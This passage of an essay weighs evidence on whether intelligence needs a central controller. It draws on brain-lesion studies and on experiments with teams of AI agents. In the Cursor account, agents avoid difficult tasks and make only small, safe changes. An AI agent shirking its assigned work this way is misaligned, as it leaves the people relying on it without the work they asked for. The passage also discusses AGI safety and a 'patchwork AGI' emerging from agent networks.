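Studies of how abilities develop are more informative, because the theories predict different patterns of growth. If g causes both vocabulary and reasoning, vocabulary shouldn't affect how fast reasoning improves after accounting for g. On the older "investment" theory, people use reasoning to acquire knowledge, so reasoning should predict gains in vocabulary but not the reverse. Mutualism predicts that each affects the other's growth.

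*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* compares these predictions in 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. The mutualism model fitted best. But the study was observational, so an unmeasured factor, such as better schooling, might have contributed to both gains. The result also covers only two abilities over a short period.

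Training experiments, in which people practise working-memory tasks for weeks, test the idea more directly. In a 2016 review, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme found improvements on similar memory tasks but no convincing evidence of better reasoning. This is a problem for any theory on which improving one central ability quickly improves the rest. Defenders of process overlap theory could answer that people learned tricks for the tasks without improving their executive processes, and defenders of mutualism could answer that the benefits take years to build up.

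*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* combines the theories in a model where abilities strengthen one another, some abilities have more connections than others, and each test samples several. In this model, the best-connected abilities correlate very strongly with g even though they aren't its sole cause. A close correlation between g and working memory, for example, would therefore not show that working memory is the sole cause of g.

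### Brain regions that many tasks share

The neuroscientist John Duncan and his colleagues have found brain regions that become more active when almost any kind of task gets harder. They call these regions the multiple-demand system. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem, Glasser and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed map of the system, based on brain scans of 449 people.

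The researchers divided the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into 180 areas on each side and compared brain activity in three pairs of tasks. The first pair was an easier memory task and a harder one, in which people saw a series of pictures and said whether each matched the picture two places back. The other pairs were easy and hard reasoning about shapes and textures, and listening to stories and spoken arithmetic. Ten areas on each side formed a core that responded strongly in all three comparisons, and another 17 around them responded more weakly. The core areas lie far apart in the frontal and parietal lobes, but their activity rises and falls together even when people are resting. Each area responds a little more to some tasks than to others.

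Assem and colleagues suggest that the multiple-demand network assembles the parts of a task by selecting what is relevant from elsewhere in the brain and putting it into the right roles. *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* (Shashidhara, Assem and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that fits this idea. In the study, 37 people did three tasks, which involved remembering earlier pictures, switching between rules, and holding back a response. They did each task with pictures of faces and with pictures of buildings. Activity in the multiple-demand regions differed strongly between tasks, while the difference between faces and buildings was clearest in visual areas.

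We would expect this of a run-time controller, which has to represent what the brain is doing more than the material it is working on. But a region could track the current task without having chosen it. Scans also can't show that a region is necessary for a task. For example, language tasks often activate both sides of the brain, but usually only damage to the left side causes language problems.

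### What brain damage shows

If the multiple-demand system is necessary for solving new problems, damage to it should reduce "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve problems that depend little on prior knowledge. In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010), a study of 80 patients, damage to the system's proposed frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage elsewhere did not.

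Language regions lie next to multiple-demand regions, so an injury that appears to affect general reasoning might instead affect language. To rule this out, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues returned to the same 80 patients in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*. They used scans of healthy people to estimate how likely each point in the brain was to belong to each system. If 60% of healthy people showed multiple-demand activity at a point, damage there counted as 0.6 of a damaged point. They also estimated each patient's fluid intelligence before the injury from age and a reading test, and compared it with the patient's current scores.

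| Damage to | Correlation with change in fluid intelligence | Correlation with verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand system | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| Language system | 0.04 | −0.28 |

Verbal fluency here means how many words beginning with a given letter a person can produce in a minute, adjusted for fluid intelligence. Damage to each system predicted its own kind of deficit and not the other, which counts against the idea that all brain damage simply reduces a general capacity. Multiple-demand damage had only a modest effect on fluid intelligence, accounting for about 9% of the variation in how much patients had lost. In the 44 patients whose damage was only in the frontal lobes, the correlation was −0.26.

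Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, reached a different conclusion after testing 227 patients with brain damage and 165 healthy people. On a 12-item test of visual patterns, the healthy group averaged 8.7, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes 8.1, patients with left frontal damage 7.7 and patients with right frontal damage 6.5. Only the frontal groups did clearly worse than the healthy group. Patients with damage to the multiple-demand network did no worse than patients without it, and the extent of this damage didn't predict their scores.

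This is a serious challenge to Duncan's theory, but the comparison has weaknesses. Of the 176 patients with usable scans, only 23 had no multiple-demand damage. Cipolotti and colleagues measured damage as the share of each injury that lay inside the system, so a tiny injury entirely inside it scores 100%, while a large one that destroys most of the system may score much less. They acknowledge that their failure to find an effect doesn't exclude one. On the other hand, the 2010 study had only nine patients with purely parietal damage, and its strong correlation of about −0.65 in that group didn't reappear among the 20 parietal patients in the newer study.

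Which side of the brain matters also seems to depend on the test. Cipolotti's group had earlier found that only right frontal damage significantly impaired performance on a test of visual patterns, and only left frontal damage did so on a more verbal test. In *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, Barbey, Colom and colleagues gave 182 patients a broad set of verbal and visual tests and linked lower scores to damage on the left. If a single general mechanism handled both kinds of problem, damage to it should impair both about equally. These results suggest that different parts of the frontal lobes work on different material, although they may perform similar operations on it.

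The connections between modules matter too. In 241 patients, *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) linked losses in general intelligence (g) to damage in a limited set of frontal and parietal areas and in the nerve fibres between them. The paper interprets this to mean that general intelligence depends on combining verbal, visual, memory and executive processes. If so, damage to the fibres could impair general ability even if every module still worked.

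Some patients with frontal damage can understand and remember a rule but fail to follow it. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* calls this goal neglect. Goal neglect is good evidence that something in a healthy brain helps keep behaviour in line with a goal.

The controlling process may be more than one thing, however. According to *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, loss of fluid intelligence entirely explains why patients with frontal lobe damage do poorly on some classic executive tests, such as sorting cards by a rule they have to discover. It doesn't explain their difficulty with multitasking, which requires them to keep a main goal in mind while working on smaller ones. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) describes the same contrast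 between classic tests and more lifelike tasks. A person can therefore remain able to solve puzzles but be unable to organise a morning's errands.

### Where the specialists come from

The brain has specialised parts. Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave adults unable to tell faces apart while they still recognise other objects. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* notes a very rare opposite condition, in which people recognise faces but not objects. Together, the two conditions show that recognising faces isn't just a harder version of recognising objects.

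These specialists may still be learned rather than inborn. At six months, babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay treats this narrowing as strong evidence against a general method of perception, but it is at least as good evidence that learning produces the specialist, because babies get better at the faces they see. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing any faces didn't develop the usual brain regions for faces, though they did develop regions for other things, such as hands.

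Cortex can also take on work it doesn't normally do. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay that argues for a single learning method throughout the cortex, describes an experiment from 2000 in which researchers redirected nerve fibres from ferrets' eyes to the cortex that normally handles sound. This cortex developed cells like those in visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though less well than usual. In people born blind, the visual cortex helps with reading braille. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, which they interpret mainly with visual cortex.

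These results would be very surprising if each area of cortex had an inborn program for one job, but less so if much of the cortex learns in a similar way and specialises according to the signals it receives. Most people have the same specialised areas in the same places, but this could be because the same nerve fibres arrive there.

Other neuroscientists think the case for re-use is overstated. In 2023 Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed classic examples and argued that the brain strengthens abilities an area already had rather than giving it a new function. For example, the visual cortex of sighted people may already contribute a little to touch and hearing, and blindness might only increase this contribution. Re-use also has limits, since an adult who loses the face region usually doesn't recover by training another part of the brain, though children adapt much better.

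Even so, the evidence favours a mixture of the compact and ensemble hypotheses. People seem to have a fairly general way of learning skills, but the skills are often narrow, as the memory-training experiments suggest. If much of the cortex learns in the same way, that process could also produce many of the tools in Hanson's toolbox without evolution having to design each one.

### Three jobs in one brain

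The brain's design process had at least two stages. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, which can hold about 6 billion bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Even if the whole genome described the brain, it could supply only about one bit for every 16,000 connections. So natural selection can only have shaped the general layout, the drives, and the rules for growing and learning. Experience has to settle most of the rest, which means a person's own learning helps design their modules.

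The multiple-demand system is the best candidate for run-time control, and goal neglect shows what can go wrong without such control. But the system's core consists of twenty scattered areas, and nobody has shown that one of them directs the others. They might choose the next step by competing, as modules do in a global workspace. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* proposes a more central controller, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that it compares to a computer's central processor. Assem and colleagues found multiple-demand activity in the caudate, part of the basal ganglia, but activity during hard tasks is far from proof of central control.

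Neuroscientists understand part of how the brain assigns credit. Many neurons that release the chemical dopamine fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. This closely resembles temporal-difference learning, the technique behind Holland's bucket brigade. But these neurons send much the same signal to large areas of the brain, so the signal doesn't show which part deserves the credit. Researchers have proposed several ways the brain might work out what each connection contributed, but haven't agreed on one.

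## What groups of AI agents show

Researchers can compare how well groups of AI agents perform with and without a coordinator, but they can't rebuild a brain without its multiple-demand system to make the same comparison. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly uses a tool, such as a search engine or a code editor, reads the result and decides what to do next.

Groups of AI agents are a direct but imperfect test of whether many parts can do without a controller. Each agent is already a trained general system that could attempt the whole task alone, unlike a module that can only see a lamp and flip a switch. When a team succeeds, most of the optimisation may come from its members' training. The experiments can therefore show what different kinds of organisation add when the agents are already capable, but they provide little evidence about whether organisation could make a group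 of simple parts capable.

### Teams with and without a coordinator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss their work as equals over several rounds. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent divides up the task, checks the others' work and combines it. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the other agents talk to each other.

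The latest version of the study has 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, though one of the models was no longer available for two of the sets. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. These are the average success rates for five of the six sets:

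| Task | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's (centralised teams on financial analysis) to 70.0% worse (independent teams in Minecraft). On the sixth set, typing commands into a computer terminal, single agents succeeded 34% of the time, independent teams 35% and centralised teams 28%. The software and terminal sets had only 20 tasks each, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences there.

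The agents' logs suggest why the tasks differ so much. When a team assesses a merger, one agent can read the news while another goes through official filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and didn't get far with any of them. To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and presses a button. The centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the look-up is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory. The team used up its budget on messages about the job.

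Across all the tasks, decentralised teams succeeded 47.7% of the time, single agents 46.6%, centralised teams 46.3%, hybrid teams 45.2% and independent teams 37.0%. On average, teams with a coordinator did about as well as teams whose agents talked as equals, but teams whose agents had no contact did much worse.

It isn't clear that teams and single agents used equal amounts of compute in this comparison. Kim and colleagues write that they gave both the same total budget, but they also report that the teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens. If the teams did use more, the table makes them look better than they would in an equal comparison. By the study's measure, a single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as a centralised or decentralised team.

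### How errors spread

Suppose one of three agents misreads a company's revenue as $40 million when it is $400 million. If the agents work independently, the wrong figure goes straight into the final answer. A coordinator may notice that the figure conflicts with what the other two agents found, and those two may also notice if they can see it.

The study's error counts fit this picture. In roughly 16–25% of cases, single agents lost track of something they had already established. The rate was 24% for independent teams, 11% for decentralised teams and 8% for centralised ones. Agents that read each other's work as equals therefore caught most of the errors that a coordinator caught. Teams also make errors that a single agent can't, such as two agents misunderstanding who is doing what. Such errors were rare in centralised and decentralised teams (2% and 3%) but reached 12% in hybrid teams,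 which have the most complicated communication rules.

Kim and colleagues summarise the spread of errors with an "amplification factor" of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. The factor is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of how much more often a team fails. Independent teams failed 63% of the time, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed 53% of the time. Once the researchers accounted for other measures, such as efficiency, the amplification factor had no clear effect of its own on success.

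The poor results of independent teams also don't count against the jury theorem, because these teams never vote. The final step only pastes their answers together, so the errors don't cancel out.

### Why gains shrink as single agents improve

According to Kim and colleagues, using a team tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. This is partly because a better agent has less room to improve. One that succeeds 35% of the time could almost triple its score, while one that succeeds 80% of the time can improve by a quarter at most. The overhead of coordination doesn't shrink in the same way, so at some point it exceeds what the team could still gain.

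They call this their most robust result, but I think they overstate it. In the basic version of a statistical model fitted to all 260 results, the term for shrinking gains was significant. It was no longer clearly significant after they corrected for testing many terms at once, or for having results from only six sets of tasks. The term that survived both corrections shows that scores are higher on tasks where single agents score higher, as expected. Better evidence comes from the software and terminal tests, where the 45% threshold agreed with the results for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set. The office tasks are an exception, since decentralised teams did slightly better there than single agents that already succeeded 63% of the time.

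If the pattern holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for many of today's tasks. But people also give better models harder tasks, so there may always be some that a single agent fails more than half the time.

Adding agents doesn't get round the problem, because they spend more and more of their time communicating. The researchers estimate the total number of turns that a team of n agents takes as

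turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. Going from three agents to six nearly triples the number of turns, so with a fixed budget each turn has to be much shorter. The formula comes from averages over a few small teams, and the figure for ten agents is an extrapolation. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams using the weaker of two Google models did best with seven members, and decentralised teams using the stronger model did best with fewer.

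### What the coordinator contributes

One of the study's smaller experiments bears directly on whether a group's ability lies in its controller. The researchers built centralised web-research teams that each mixed a strong and a weak model from one of three companies. For all three companies, teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator with strong workers also beat a team in which every agent was strong, by 42% to 32%. For the other two companies, mixing made centralised teams worse.

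A report from industry gives more support to hierarchy. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described its attempts to run hundreds of agents on a single project. At first all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, which only one agent could change at a time. Agents kept the file locked for too long, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three. When Cursor removed the locks, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

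Cursor then split the agents into planners, which explored the code and created tasks, and workers, which each finished a task without talking to other workers. This solved most of the coordination problems, and the agents kept working on a web browser for about a week. Cursor also tried adding an agent to check and merge the others' work, but dropped it because it delayed them more than it helped.

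Cursor was describing its own product and didn't publish a controlled comparison, so its account is weaker evidence than an experiment. It still suggests why small and large teams might need to be organised differently. Three agents can read everything the others write, but hundreds can't, and then someone has to assign the unattractive jobs. Cursor's planners resemble Minsky's small managers because they divide up the work but don't supervise each step.

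### A million steps without an error

In the teams discussed so far, each agent had a substantial part of the task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each agent only one step.

Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In an experiment from mid-2025, the leading models could reliably solve the puzzle with five or six disks when they had to write out all the moves themselves, but failed completely with a few more.

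Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model. Each agent received the rules, the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It replied with the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next agent. *LEAD* (2026) calls this kind of set-up "atomic decomposition" and uses it as a baseline for Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle with sliding checkers. The advantage of this set-up is that no agent has to read a long record of earlier moves, in which mistakes and irrelevant details build up.

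Even a very reliable model would fail somewhere in a million moves, so several agents answered each step and voted. The vote continued until one answer was three ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, the winner must lead by k votes, and there are s steps, the chance of completing the whole task without an error is

(1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)^(−s)

Suppose the model gets one move in a thousand wrong. With one answer per move, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 right is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵. If the winning answer must lead by two votes, the chance rises to about 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task a thousand times as long would need a slightly larger lead.

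Voting works this well only because the steps are small. An agent that had to produce 10,000 moves at a time would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts, so getting even two correct answers to agree would take an enormous number of attempts.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and they mostly were. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full experiment, though, a few steps were unusually error-prone for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers had noticed that a confused model tends to write long or badly formatted answers, so they discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. This made two agents less likely to get the same step wrong. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

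### Who solved the puzzle

At almost every point in the puzzle, three moves are legal and only one belongs to the shortest solution. Measured against random legal moves, that solution therefore counts as more than 1.6 million bits of optimisation. But the solution is like the string of ten million matching digits, because a beginner could write a program of a few lines that produces it.

The strategy in every prompt was essentially that program in words. The researchers chose it and decided what counted as a step and what each agent needed to know. The agents only had to apply a known rule repeatedly, much as the modules in the lock with twenty lamps copy an answer that is already in the wiring. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether agents can carry out a solution they are given, without testing whether they can find one. They add that language models usually suggest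 the same strategy when they aren't given one.

The experiment does show that unreliable parts can form an extremely reliable whole with hardly any control at run time. An ordinary program passes the disks' position from one step to the next and counts the votes. It has no information about which moves are good, and neither the program nor any agent tracks the whole solution.

Finding the steps is the harder problem. Around 2019 the research organisation Ought studied this with people, under the name "factored cognition". In one trial, programmers worked on a problem for ten minutes each and knew only what earlier participants had written down. They had to divide up the work as they went along, whereas Meyerson and colleagues did this in advance. Ought's trials were small and did not establish how many problems people can divide up this way.

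Meyerson and colleagues have begun to automate the splitting of tasks. In a second system, some agents propose ways to split a task in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. They describe early results on multiplying large numbers as promising. Multiplication is an easy case, because people learn at school how to break it into steps. The researchers ask whether there are important problems that nobody can break up like this, or for which finding the steps would take too much computation. Fodor would have said that deciding what to believe is such a problem.

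### Debate inside one model

A single model may also behave like a group. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their thinking before they answer. The text often reads like an argument, with remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right" followed by a different approach. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that these models reason well because they simulate a conversation between people with different views, and the disagreement leads them to better answers. The paper mentions Minsky's society of mind as a forerunner.

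They collected answers to 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from closely related ordinary models. Another language model then searched the text for signs of conversation. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask a question and answer it, and 21 points more likely to switch to another point of view. These comparisons are between answers to the same problem and adjust for length, since longer text has more room for such signs.

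The researchers also intervened in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They identified a pattern in its activity that goes with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. An example of this type of puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When the researchers weakened the pattern instead, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

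This is a large effect, but it may have more to do with surprise than with conversation. When the researchers strengthened patterns chosen at random, those connected with conversation improved accuracy by only about four points more than those that weren't. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results against the target far more often, a habit that would help even a person working alone solve more of these puzzles.

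In a third experiment, the researchers trained a small model on the puzzles, rewarding it for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it began to ask itself questions and contradict itself without being rewarded for doing so. Before repeating this training, they trained some copies on worked solutions written as dialogues, and others on solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. After 40 rounds, the first group solved 38% of the puzzles and the second 28%. With another small model, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 rounds. However, the first model eventually caught up without any worked solutions, so the dialogues seem to have helped it learn faster without raising the accuracy it could reach.

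These results have at least three possible interpretations. The model might be simulating a group whose members differ in what they know. It might be more like one person who imagines what others would say. Or it might have learned that checking and changing its approach help, and be writing this as dialogue because people often do. Kim, Lai and colleagues deliberately do not choose between the first two, and they argue against the idea that the dialogue is only a matter of style.

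Their method can't easily separate the three. To test the language model that identifies the voices, they gave it transcripts of real debates, and it estimated the number of speakers well even without their names. But a real debate has several speakers, so the test doesn't show what the method would do with one person thinking aloud.

Even on the first reading, the voices aren't modules or sub-agents in the sense used here. The same network writes all of them, each has access to everything the others have written, and training rewards the whole text for its final answer. The text works rather like a global workspace, because whatever the model writes down is available to all its later calculations. The study is therefore evidence that variety and criticism help a search, but not that the search needs separate parts.

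### General ability from a network of agents

The most ambitious claim about groups of agents is that general intelligence could appear in a network before any single system has it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people can routinely do. The idea is close to Drexler's set of services, which they cite, and to Kilov's archipelago of experts.

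For this to happen, the agents would need complementary skills, which they could get from different tools or from software designed for different kinds of work. They would also need to find one another and communicate, and companies are already developing shared standards for this. Putting an agent to work must also be cheap, or the network will stay too sparse. Tomašev and colleagues expect economic incentives to favour such networks, because most jobs don't justify the cost of the most capable model when a cheaper specialist is good enough.

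In their main example, one agent coordinates the writing of a financial report. It asks a second agent to collect news and filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, and then combines the results. They think a better coordinator could turn a loose network into a general intelligence quite suddenly. But they also think a general intelligence could form without a central coordinator, if agents borrow skills from one another or buy them in a market. People could be part of the network too, as long as they do only narrow jobs and the agents set the goals.

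A patchwork AGI would have no obvious moment of creation, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest a test for recognising one. The network must routinely solve tasks that none of its members can solve alone, and these tasks must span a broad enough range of mental abilities. The Tower of Hanoi system meets the first condition, but only for a single puzzle and with agents that all have the same skills. No experiment described here comes close to meeting the second condition. The teams that did so well at financial analysis, for example, lost to a single agent at crafting in Minecraft.

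The hypothesis also depends on single systems staying uneven in ability for long enough. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could complete only software tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours. By May 2026 METR, which made that measurement, estimated one model's limit at 16 hours or more. If teams help less as single agents improve, this progress makes a network less likely to reach general intelligence before a single system does.

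Networks could still matter afterwards. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss four routes by which AI might go on to become more capable than large organisations of people, one of which is large collectives of agents. They estimate that the computing available to AI, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If this continued for ten years, ten billion copies of a model could run for each one running today, which is more than the number of people alive.

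How much such a crowd could do depends on what the copies add to one another. They can divide up work that splits into parts, as in financial analysis, and produce many attempts for an outside test to choose from, as in AlphaEvolve. They can also outvote one another's random mistakes, as in the Tower of Hanoi, but voting won't correct a mistake that they all make.

The evidence so far on whether mixing different models helps is discouraging. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. The centralised teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. The decentralised teams did 2 points better, and the researchers attributed most of that gain to the stronger model in each team. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so they may differ less than they seem to.
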